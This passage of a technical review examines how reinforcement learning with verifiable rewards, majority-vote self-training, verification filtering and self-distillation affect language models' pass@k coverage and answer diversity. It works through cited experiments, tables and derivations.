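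That doesn't rule out the crossovers. Yang estimated that, for ProRL at 16,000 tokens, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts each would detect a real loss of the expected size only 21% of the time. Reaching 80% would take about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts per problem, because a late loss depends on a few percent of the problems. For another model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, the chance of detecting the loss under a strict threshold was 88% with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts each, but 49% with 1,000 problems and 512 attempts each.

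### How token limits change the result

An answer that reaches the token limit before it finishes counts as wrong. This often lowers the base model's score more than the trained model's, because the base model tends to write longer or less orderly solutions. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | Crossover |
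|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Supported |

A tight token limit hid this crossover by cutting off solutions that the base model would have finished. A tight limit can also make the trained model score below its base model. On coding problems, a 2,000-token limit cut off 50% of the base model's answers and 61% to 82% of the trained models' answers. Both trained models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, then scored below the base model at every *k* up to 64. With an 8,000-token limit, the results did not support a loss for either model.

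For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any in DeepScaleR's training data, and allowed 32,000 tokens per answer. Each model made 128 attempts per problem. The table gives the trained model's lead over its base in percentage points.

| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts | First loss, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | 11 to 61 attempts |
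| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | 12 to 63 attempts |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No supported loss |

The token limit probably doesn't explain the two supported crossovers, since it still cut off 7.8% of the base model's answers but under 1% of the trained models'. The ProRL result shows that long training doesn't always prevent a loss on competition mathematics, but it doesn't cover the other domains where ProRL's developers claim gains. The contrast with the 7-billion-parameter models doesn't show that size prevents crossovers, because those models were also trained differently and a loss might appear only after more than 128 attempts.

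### Up to 4,096 attempts

Public models differ in too many ways to isolate what causes a crossover, so Yang also trained five models from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. He trained four with GRPO for 100 updates, using groups of 4, 8 or 16 answers and, in one case, a weaker KL penalty. He trained the fifth with supervised fine-tuning on the 1,405 training problems that had reference solutions. He tested them on 3,000 new problems, with 256 attempts at each problem and 4,096 new attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

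GRPO raised pass@1 by about 23 percentage points in the run with groups of 8, compared with 12 for supervised fine-tuning. But all four GRPO models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, and at 4,096 attempts they were still behind by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The supervised fine-tuned model stayed ahead of the base model throughout, and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts.

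The evidence is stronger for the supervised fine-tuned model's gain than for the GRPO models' loss. Only the GRPO run with groups of 8 had a supported crossover, with its first loss between 95 and 791 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, the bands for all four GRPO runs included zero, while the whole band for supervised fine-tuning was above zero.

The comparison also changes both the training method and the source of the solutions. Supervised fine-tuning imitated solutions from outside the model, while GRPO learned from the model's own attempts. The advantage of supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from the outside solutions rather than from imitation itself, which would fit the distillation result of Yue and colleagues. Self-distillation is also imitation, yet it can flatten the pass@k curve.

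In a separate test on 1,000 problems, the base model averaged 18.2 different final answers per problem in 256 attempts, compared with about 4 for the GRPO models and 8.6 for the fine-tuned model. The most common answer made up 51% of the base model's attempts, at least 83% of the GRPO models' and 69% of the fine-tuned model's.

Results at 256 attempts also predicted results at 4,096 poorly. Before the longer test, Yang fitted a statistical model to the results of the shorter one. It predicted that at 4,096 attempts the GRPO run with groups of 4 would be ahead of the base model and the fine-tuned model would be behind it. Instead, the GRPO run was behind the base model and the fine-tuned model was ahead. Success rates of 0.001 and 0.00001 both usually produce no successes in 256 attempts, but in 4,096 attempts the chance of at least one success is 98% at the higher rate and 4% at the lower.

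### Problems of equal difficulty diverge

Yang found that problems with the same success rate before training often have very different rates afterwards. This counts against the simple account of the crossover, in which training makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder, because that account predicts similar rates. For example, ProRL's base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. When he split ProRL's attempts into two halves, the counts for the first problem were 53 and 52 out of 64, so chance can't explain the difference between the problems. In every pair of models he examined, success rates on problems of equal base difficulty diverged by more than sampling noise would allow.

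This spread lowers pass@k even when average accuracy rises. A problem solved on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, but a problem solved on 0.01% of attempts has only a 2.5% chance. Suppose two problems start at 1%, and training moves one to 50% and the other to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 25%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%. The average pass@256 falls because the improved problem was already at 92% and can gain at most 8 points, while the other loses 90.

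Yang offers an explanation based on where the base model's wrong answers are concentrated. For a policy that maximizes reward with a KL penalty of weight β and also sharpens the base model's probabilities as a temperature *T* below 1 would, he derives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p} + h + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

where *p* and *q* are a problem's success rates before and after training. The term *h* compares how concentrated the correct and the wrong answers are. It is low when the wrong answers are concentrated on one option. Without sharpening, at *T* = 1, *h* is zero and every problem that the base model can solve becomes easier. The KL-regularized optimum therefore can't cause a crossover by itself.

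Whether sharpening raises or lowers the success rate on a problem depends on how the model's probability is spread over wrong answers. Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly with probability 0.1. On the first, a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.9. On the second, 90 wrong answers have 0.01 each. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Before the reward has any effect, this lowers the success rate to 1.2% on the first problem and raises it to 53% on the second.

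The late loss comes from a small number of problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did, which Yang calls *locked* problems. On the 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR and ProRL each had 33 locked problems, or 3.1%. Each also solved 11 or 12 problems that the base model never solved, which leaves the net loss of about two percentage points. Across all the pairs that crossed, about 2% to 3% of problems were locked. After he allowed for the spread, hard problems became easier on average.

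Some of his evidence for locking is weaker than it looks. Removing the locked problems eliminates every crossover, but at the largest number of attempts this is true by definition, because only gains and ties remain. He also points to 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR never solved 59% of these, and ProRL never solved 44%. But even without further training, a model with a success rate of 1 in 128 would fail all 128 new attempts about 37% of the time.

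Repeated sampling and the answers themselves are better evidence. In the earlier test at 16,000 tokens, 13 of ProRL's 22 locked problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each. Over 99% of the attempts finished with a properly formatted answer, so they weren't running out of tokens. In the competition test, the most common wrong answer to each problem accounted for 51% to 58% of the attempts at locked problems, compared with 32% for problems of similar difficulty that weren't locked. In about half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer.

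Yang then gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution by the base model and let it continue. He used nine locked problems for which he had a complete, verified solution, so the base model's success wasn't a lucky guess. With the first 128 tokens of the solution, ProRL never reached the right answer. With 2,048 tokens it succeeded 2.3% of the time, and with 4,096, nearly the whole solution, 17% of the time. The correct answer to one locked competition problem is 179/250, but the trained model answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In its reasoning, it identified the overlapping regions that account for the difference, then expressed doubt and returned to the simpler calculation.

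### Solutions that training never samples

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the loss to the small groups of answers that GRPO uses. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time. All eight answers then get the same reward, so the problem contributes almost nothing to the update. Updates from other problems still change the shared parameters and make the model more certain. The rare correct solution may become too unlikely to sample before training has reinforced it often enough.

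Yang's results support the part about shared parameters. The 1,060 competition problems excluded DeepScaleR's training data, so DeepScaleR had not trained on the 33 problems it lost. Training on other problems must have caused those losses. But in Zhou's simplified model, training converges on the right answer when the base model's success rate is above some threshold and on the wrong answer when it is below. That can't explain the two AIME problems that started with the same success rate and ended with very different ones.

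If the cause is that groups of samples miss rare solutions, larger groups should help, but they would have to be very large. A group of 16 misses a solution with a 1% chance of being sampled 85% of the time, which may be why group size made little difference in Yang's runs. Yue and colleagues found a small improvement in pass@k when they increased the group size from 8 to 32.

Zhou proposes sampling eight answers from the base model for every training problem. If none is correct, the method skips the GRPO update for that problem and penalizes the model for moving away from the base. He reports that the method reaches a pass@256 of 73.0% on new Omni-MATH problems, compared with 69.1% for the base model and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO.

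These figures aren't reliable as independent evidence. On both benchmarks, the pass@1 and pass@256 scores for the base model and the first GRPO run are identical to those of Yue and colleagues, though Zhou says he measured them in his own runs. He also reports an average of 654 lost problems in the group with rare solutions but 201 across all groups, which can't both be right if they count the same thing. The argument about small groups doesn't depend on these numbers, but the claimed benefit of his method does.

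### When coverage grows

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both gains and losses in coverage. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested them with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Training most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's coverage of BoxNet also grew, although its pass@1 fell.

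The training data mattered too. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training reversed the direction of the change in its coverage of CodeContests, a programming benchmark. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the training data, the benchmark and the base model, and that large gains generally occur where the base model's coverage is low. If a base model already solves 96% of a benchmark, training can raise its coverage by at most 4 percentage points but could lower it by much more.

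They explain both the falls and the rises in coverage by separating how a model chooses a strategy from how well it carries it out. Training strengthens strategies that work on many of the training problems, and this preference carries over to similar new problems. Coverage falls on problems where none of the favoured strategies works, and rises where training strengthens a working strategy that the base model seldom used. If a model uses the only working strategy once in 2,000 attempts and always carries it out correctly, its pass@1024 is 40%. Using that strategy once in 200 attempts raises pass@1024 to 99% without adding any new strategy. Broader coverage at 1,024 attempts is therefore compatible with the view that RLVR only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has.

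Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the strategies in Qwen's answers to 240 questions, with 16 answers per question before training and 16 after. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. On one coding question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to search. These strategies may not be new to the model, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

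*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that models in 2026 have solved problems that no AI had solved before. To tell whether RLVR created this ability, we would need to know how many of those problems their base models could solve in as many attempts.

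## What happens when a model's filtered or better-informed answers are trained back into it?

A model can often give a better answer with help. A search procedure can explore many partial solutions, a program can pick the best of a hundred attempts, or a developer can put a worked solution in the prompt. This help takes extra computation, or information that users won't have. Developers therefore train the model on the improved answers so that it produces them without help, and they often repeat this with the newly trained model.

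Researchers call one round of filtering and fine-tuning *rejection sampling*. *Expert iteration* repeats these rounds, often with a search procedure as the expert, so each search starts from a model trained on the previous search's results. Self-distillation instead gets better answers by including help in the prompt. Each method's effect on variety depends on its criterion for better answers.

### Two filters on the running example

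In the running example, where A, B and C start at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a perfect checker removes the wrong answer C and leaves A and B in their original ratio of 2 to 1. The best policy under KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the same ratio, but filtering reaches that ratio without the small steps that favour A. A second round of filtering removes nothing, so any further loss of diversity comes only from sampling. With 100 kept answers per round, the probability that two draws use different strategies starts at 0.44 and falls by about 1% per round.

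The checker shifts the training set toward questions the model already solves often. With 16 attempts per question, a question the model solves 90% of the time adds about 14 correct answers on average, while one it solves 5% of the time adds 0.8. Developers can limit the number of answers per question, but a limit doesn't help when every attempt fails, which happens 44% of the time at a 5% success rate.

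Without a checker, the developer could keep an answer only when a second independent draw agrees with it. This squares the probabilities, and rescaling gives 0.78 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.02 for C. A second round gives 0.94, 0.06 and 0.001. Each round has the same effect as halving the temperature. The wrong answer, C, nearly disappears, but B, which is correct, also loses most of its probability. If A were wrong and B and C were correct, the two rounds would lower accuracy from 40% to 6%.

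The result also depends on what counts as agreement. In mathematics, developers usually compare only final results, which are the same for A and B. One round then gives 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, and leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged. Training on this kind of agreement therefore concentrates a model's answers on one result per question, but it need not favour one strategy for reaching it.

### Votes and confidence as rewards

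When the correct answers are unknown, reinforcement learning can reward a model for agreement among its own answers or for confidence. In majority-vote training, the model attempts a question several times and earns a reward for each attempt that matches the most common answer. Confidence rewards favour answers with a high log probability or low entropy at each token. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows that all of these rewards push a model towards a sharper version of its initial distribution.

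Sharpening can raise accuracy a great deal without correcting any answer that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 70 questions correctly 60% of the time and another 30 correctly 40% of the time, and each question has only one possible wrong answer. Its average accuracy is 54%. If it learns to always give its most common answer, it scores 70%, but the original model could already have scored 70% by taking a majority vote over many attempts. On the 30 harder questions, its accuracy falls from 40% to zero. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to one, whether or not it is right.

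Training could still correct errors indirectly, because what a model learns from questions it usually gets right may change its answers to others. In experiments reported by He and colleagues, training on a small set of questions improved reasoning even when the majority votes were wrong. But such gains may not come from the votes. Robert and Qader cite findings that even random rewards can raise the scores of Qwen models, though not those of two other model families.

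*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used majority votes to train models on three sets of mathematics problems, then tested them on separate competition problems. Average accuracy peaked at about twice the base model's, but started to decline after roughly 400 to 600 training steps. Stopping at the peak preserves the gain, but finding the peak requires a small set of problems with known answers.

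*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a longer run with a worse result. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to a question about the mass of sugar in a solution and to another about the top speed of a wheel, even though its reasoning had reached the correct result in both cases. All the attempts agreed on 0, so they all earned the full reward.

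This may happen because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so one answer that produces agreement everywhere is easier to learn than a different answer for each question. Sharpening the answers to each question separately can't explain it, because 0 was presumably not the model's usual answer to either question at the start. Once the model gives the same answer everywhere, accuracy can fall far below what the original model's votes would have achieved.

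*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced this kind of collapse mainly to the final answer. During majority-vote training, the probabilities of answer tokens moved far from the original model's, while those of reasoning tokens moved much more slowly. *Co-rewarding* (2025) similarly found that after a majority-vote collapse on mathematics, models performed about as well as before on coding and general-knowledge tests, whereas a collapse under confidence rewards lowered those scores too.

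As a remedy, Ye and colleagues exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, so the model can earn more reward only by changing its reasoning. They also replace the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to the share of answers that agree. To estimate this share better, they show the model pairs of its own attempts and have it answer the question again. In one test, training stayed stable when answer tokens had a quarter of their usual weight but collapsed quickly when they had three quarters.

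They also trained three models on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. The table shows the models' average results over five mathematics benchmarks. "Several attempts" means 4, 8 or 16, depending on the benchmark.

| Model | Measure | Before (%) | Majority vote (%) | Answer tokens excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | One attempt | 27.3 | 38.0 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Several attempts | 49.6 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
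| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | One attempt | 27.6 | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Several attempts | 46.3 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | One attempt | 29.7 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Several attempts | 56.8 | 52.2 | 55.2 |

Training on majority-vote answers raised the average score for one attempt and lowered it for several attempts in all three models. Llama lost the most. Before training, it solved seven of the thirty AIME 2024 problems at least once in 16 attempts, and afterward it solved two. Ye and colleagues report that Llama's overall average fell from 36.9% to 35.1% and conclude that the model converged on wrong answers, but that average combines both measures, and Llama's score for one attempt rose. Models trained with their own method lost less variety, although two of the three still scored lower with several attempts than before training.

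Better engineering may only postpone the collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, every method that rewards agreement or confidence improved the model at first and then damaged it. The timing depended on what the model knew at the start rather than on the training settings. In tests by Ye and colleagues, a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, did not collapse early, but majority-vote training still damaged it later.

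### A theory of self-rewarding

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a simple version of this loop, in which the reward for an answer is the log probability that the model itself assigns to it. Each round maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty of weight β for moving away from the previous version. Putting the reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

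$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y)/\beta} = \pi_t(y)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities, as the agreement filter does. With β = 0.1, one round raises them to the eleventh power, which makes A about 2,000 times as likely as B.

One measure of a starting model is the average of one divided by the probability of its most likely answer, which is 1.67 for the running example. A large value means the model spreads its probability over many answers. One round provably can't reliably sharpen such a model unless it uses enough samples. Over repeated rounds, however, the influence of the starting model shrinks exponentially, and the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where *n* is the number of samples per round.

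In the theorem, Fu and colleagues count a model as failing on a question if it gives its own most likely answer a probability of one half or less, so a model that puts 0.94 on A succeeds even if A is wrong. The proof also assumes that the most likely answer stays ahead of the next most likely answer by some minimum margin in every round. The theorem therefore explains how a model becomes more decisive, but whether its accuracy improves depends on whether its most likely answers were right to begin with.

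### Verification by an outside source

A model may produce good answers without being able to identify them. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task with one correct solution that a program can check. When the model generated a single answer, it was within 1% of the correct solution in 20.2% of cases. When beam search generated 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate the model ranked as most probable was that accurate in only 19.2%. Training only on the top-ranked candidates would therefore have discarded most of the good answers the model produced.

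They also worked out how good a filter has to be for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a share *p* of the generated answers is wrong, and the filter keeps right answers with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. Right answers outnumber wrong ones in the kept data when (1 − *p*)φ is greater than *p*ψ, or equivalently when

$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the answers a filter keeps reaches 100% accuracy if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below a threshold, and 0% if it is above. If the filter keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the threshold is 75%, so synthetic data can help even when 70% of it is wrong. Real models have limited data, and the researchers describe the perfect accuracy as idealized.

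The formula also shows why agreement is a weak substitute for verification. If a model is equally reliable on every question, a second draw agrees with a right answer with probability 1 − *p* and with a wrong one with probability *p*, so the threshold is 1 − *p*. *p* is below that threshold only when it is less than one half, which is the same condition as with no filter. A verifier has to add information about which answers are right, though it doesn't have to be perfect.

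In tests on eigenvalues and on news summaries by Llama-2, models trained on unfiltered generated answers were worse than the model that generated the answers, even with more data. Training on selected answers could produce a model better than the generator, even when the selection was imperfect. However, Llama-3 was worse than Llama-2 at selecting among Llama-2's summaries, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. These experiments measured quality rather than variety. Each matrix has only one correct set of eigenvalues, so the eigenvalue task can't show whether verification protects a second strategy like B.

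### Learning from a demonstration

According to *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), self-distillation is popular because it doesn't need a larger model as teacher, gives feedback on every token, and trains the student on text the student wrote. The teacher gets extra information, called *privileged information* because the student won't have it when it is deployed.

In the version that Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied, the student makes several attempts at a question and a checker finds the correct ones. The teacher gets one of these at random as a demonstration and assigns probabilities to every token of each attempt, and the student then learns to match those probabilities. If *d* is the demonstration and π₀ the base model, training in their theoretical analysis minimizes

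$$\mathbb{E}_{d}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot\mid x,d))\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x))$$

At the minimum, the student's log probabilities are a weighted average of the teacher's and the base model's, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Leaving out the prompt *x* for brevity, the best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{g(y)/(1+\beta)}}{Z},\qquad g(y)=\mathbb{E}_d\big[\log \pi_0(y\mid d)-\log \pi_0(y)\big]$$

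*Z* again makes the probabilities add up to one, and *g*(*y*) is the average rise in an answer's log probability when a demonstration is in the prompt. The corresponding formula for reinforcement learning has the reward in place of *g*. All correct answers get the same reward, but *g* is larger for those that resemble the usual demonstration.

Suppose that a demonstration multiplies the probability of its own strategy by eight before rescaling. Correct attempts use A two thirds of the time, so *g* is ⅔ log 8 = log 4 for A, ⅓ log 8 = log 2 for B and zero for C. Without a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies A by four and B by two, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.77, 0.19 and 0.03 after rescaling. A was twice as likely as B and is now four times as likely. If the new model supplies the demonstrations and acts as the teacher, another round raises the ratio of A to B to about 14.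 A perfect correctness filter would have kept that ratio at 2 in both rounds.

A penalty with β = 1 reduces the ratio after the first round from 4 to 2.8 but doesn't restore it to 2. Equal numbers of A and B demonstrations would restore it if each raised its own strategy by the same factor. The derivation therefore shows that self-distillation narrows the choice between two correct answers when the demonstrations, on average, give more support to the answer that was already more likely. It doesn't show that self-distillation always narrows a model.

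Nicolicioiu and colleagues also simulated a choice among 100 actions, with two separate groups of equally rewarded actions. Self-distillation settled on one group regardless of the strength of the KL penalty, while GRPO with any KL penalty kept both. However, they designed the simulated teacher to favour actions close to the demonstration, so the simulation shows the effect of that preference but doesn't test whether language models have it.

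### The graph task

They trained a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a graph task in which paths run through chains of birds, fruits or other categories. Two chains end at the target shape and the others end at a different shape. Some correct paths in the training graphs have 11 nodes and others have 15, so the model may learn only the short ones. Training used 16,000 graphs and ran for 1,000 steps, with three random seeds and four attempts per question.

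On larger graphs, where every path had 20 nodes, self-distillation had the best single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) of the methods tested, but additional attempts helped little. A third test used graphs with a link removed from the chains leading to one of the two targets, so that fewer paths worked. Self-distilled models almost never solved these graphs, even with several attempts.

The self-distilled models also used the fewest categories across 64 attempts. Models trained with GRPO used somewhat more, and they used many more when GRPO included a reward for attempts whose categories differed from those of the other attempts. In this task, the loss of variety caused failures on problems that needed an alternative path.

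More varied demonstrations didn't solve the problem. The researchers grouped correct solutions from models trained with the diversity reward into datasets of increasing variety and gave them to the teacher. The students performed well on familiar graphs, but the variety of their solutions stayed low whichever dataset the teacher received. Unequal numbers of demonstrations therefore can't be the only cause. The teacher may respond more strongly to some demonstrations than to others, or the loss of variety may come from the training steps rather than the best policy.

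### Science questions and token entropy

The same group then trained two larger models on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Some runs gave the teacher one correct attempt, and others averaged the feedback from three teachers, each given a different correct attempt. The table shows scores averaged over the four subjects and three random seeds.

| Model | Training | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) |
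|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one teacher | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three teachers | 73.4 | 78.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, one teacher | 69.1 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, three teachers | 68.7 | 75.3 |

Robert and Qader compared Qwen trained with self-distillation to Qwen trained with GRPO. The self-distilled model had a higher pass@1 (73.4 versus 71.9) but a lower pass@16 (78.5 versus 83.6). Self-distilled models therefore gained less from extra attempts than GRPO models did. Robert and Qader write that self-distillation raised Qwen's pass@1 and lowered its pass@16, but these scores don't show whether pass@16 fell below its level before training. The difference in Qwen's pass@1 is also within the variation between seeds, while the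 difference in pass@16 is larger.

Guessing may explain part of the difference in pass@16. If a question has four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time, so a model that spreads its answers over several options gets credit even if its reasoning is poor. The graph results are better evidence of lost strategies because they include a direct count of the categories used.

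Average token entropy was a misleading measure of variety in both tasks. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher entropy than the GRPO models but lower pass@16. On the graphs, the self-distilled models had lower entropy, consistent with their low variety. But adding the diversity reward to GRPO greatly increased the number of categories while leaving entropy about the same. Developers who monitor only token entropy could therefore miss a loss of useful variety.

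### The choice of divergence

The direction of the KL divergence changes the result even in the running example. With an A demonstration, the teacher gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. With a B demonstration, it gives 0.19, 0.77 and 0.03. Minimizing KL(student‖teacher) averages the logarithms of these probabilities, which produces the 0.77, 0.19 and 0.03 calculated above. Minimizing KL(teacher‖student) averages the probabilities and gives 0.68, 0.30 and 0.02. A is then only 2.3 times as likely as B, because the teacher's low probability for B after an A demonstration lowers an average of probabilities less than it lowers an average of logarithms.

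Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that when training with KL(teacher‖student) has converged, the student's average entropy equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence between them. A student that can't fully match its teacher therefore ends up less certain than the teacher. Training with KL(student‖teacher) usually makes the student more certain, although the effect can reverse if the teacher is very hard to imitate.

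They first distilled larger Qwen3 models into a base model with 0.6 billion parameters. Training with KL(teacher‖student) raised the student's entropy and training with KL(student‖teacher) lowered it, whether the student or the teacher had written the training answers. Using the student's own answers raised entropy slightly, with an effect a third to a half as large as that of the choice of divergence. The low entropy often seen after on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from the divergence usually used, KL(student‖teacher), and not from training on the student's own answers.

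Self-distillation adds a feedback loop, because a student that loses entropy can pass its lower entropy on to its next teacher. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions with different settings. By default, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between the two directions of KL divergence, and set the teacher's parameters to a moving average of the student's, keeping 95% of the old value at each update. They compared the teacher and student on the student's 100 most probable tokens at each step and grouped all other tokens together.

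Entropy didn't collapse under these defaults, but it did with either KL(student‖teacher) or the current student as the teacher without any averaging. A frozen teacher behaved much like the moving average. As long as entropy didn't collapse, changing these settings altered performance by only a few percentage points. Each run used a single random seed, but similar experiments on school mathematics problems led to similar conclusions.

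These results may help explain why token entropy was high in the science experiments of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, who followed the same published configuration that Zucchet and Linderman started from. But settings that keep token entropy high don't necessarily preserve a variety of strategies, and Zucchet and Linderman didn't test whether changing the divergence also improves pass@16 or semantic diversity.

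### How well the evidence supports the review's advice

In their review, Robert and Qader recommend giving the teacher information that the student could work out without help. They prefer plans, hints and corrections of specific mistakes to complete solutions, partly because a teacher given the solution expresses less doubt. One study they cite compared three kinds of training on the same model. Training with corrections aligned with the student's reasoning scored 5.3 points higher than training with complete solutions and 16.1 points higher than GRPO. In another study, hints worked better than final answers, but the teacher was a stronger model than the student.

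The review overstates the evidence for its rule about what a student can work out by calling the rule an established result. Robert and Qader themselves note that no study has compared all the main kinds of information in the same self-distillation setup. The scores they report from these two studies also measure accuracy, so they are of little use for judging diversity. A separate method that gave the teacher criteria for a good answer preserved diversity but improved accuracy only modestly. The corrections also have a practical drawback because another model has to write them.

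Later evidence supports only part of this advice. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared 16 kinds of information on tasks where models act in an environment over many steps. Information about mistakes often helped, and models trained to reason at length benefited less consistently, both of which agree with the review. But detailed records of successful attempts also often helped, even though they resemble the complete solutions that its advice is to avoid. The review covers only mathematics, so its ranking may not apply to other tasks.

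Robert and Qader also say that demonstrations should be diverse as well as correct, citing Nicolicioiu and colleagues. But in that paper's graph experiment, the students' variety stayed low even with more diverse demonstrations, which is evidence against this remedy. Zucchet and Linderman's entropy results better support the advice to update the teacher more slowly than the student, though these results come only from single runs.

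The review's advice on evaluation has the strongest support. It recommends measuring pass@k as well as average accuracy, using several random seeds, and comparing methods with the same amount of compute. It also recommends testing models outside the Qwen family, comparing results on older benchmarks with results on newer ones that training data is less likely to contain, and giving the teacher empty or random information as a control. If a model improves just as much with random information, the content of the demonstrations can't be the reason.

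## What is lost when a model no longer spreads its guesses?

Suppose the evidence in a question favours answer X over answer Y by 0.6 to 0.4. Among 100 questions with similar evidence, X is right in 60 and Y in 40, and the model can't tell which are which. A model that hedges gives both answers some probability, while a model that commits always answers X.

With one attempt per question, always answering X succeeds with probability 0.60. Guessing in proportion to the evidence succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. If the model has ten attempts and only one must succeed, always answering X still earns 0.60, because every attempt repeats the first. Guessing in proportion now fails only if all ten guesses miss:

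$$0.6 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.4 \times 0.6^{10} \approx 0.002$$

It therefore succeeds with probability 0.998.

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately. Suppose answer X is right 60% of the time and answer Y is right the other 40%. If the model answers X with probability *q* and Y otherwise, its average reward is 0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), or 0.4 + 0.2*q*. This rises with *q*, so training pushes *q* towards 1. Pretraining instead minimizes the average negative log probability of the right answer, which is lowest at *q* = 0.6, where the model gives each answer as often as it is right.

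Always giving the most likely answer is the right policy when the model gets one attempt, all mistakes are equally harmful and nobody can check the answer before acting on it. Varied guesses are better when a program can test each attempt, or when a further question or a medical test can separate the possibilities. They also help when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose X is right 60% of the time and Y is right 40% of the time, and missing Y does 3 units of harm while missing X does 1. Always answering X then does 1.2 units of harm on average, and always answering Y does 0.6. Y is the best single answer, but a user who sees only X can't work that out.

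### Training a model to list its candidates

A model can also hedge within one response by listing several answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to do this. Their model reasons once and then gives *K* different candidates, and its reward is the number of candidates that are correct:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i \in \mathcal{Y}^*]$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}^*$ is the set of correct answers, and a separate part of the reward discourages repeated candidates. If only one answer is correct, *R* is 1 when the list contains it and 0 otherwise, so training directly rewards success within *K* attempts. In the example, a model with *K* = 2 would list X and Y and earn the full reward every time.

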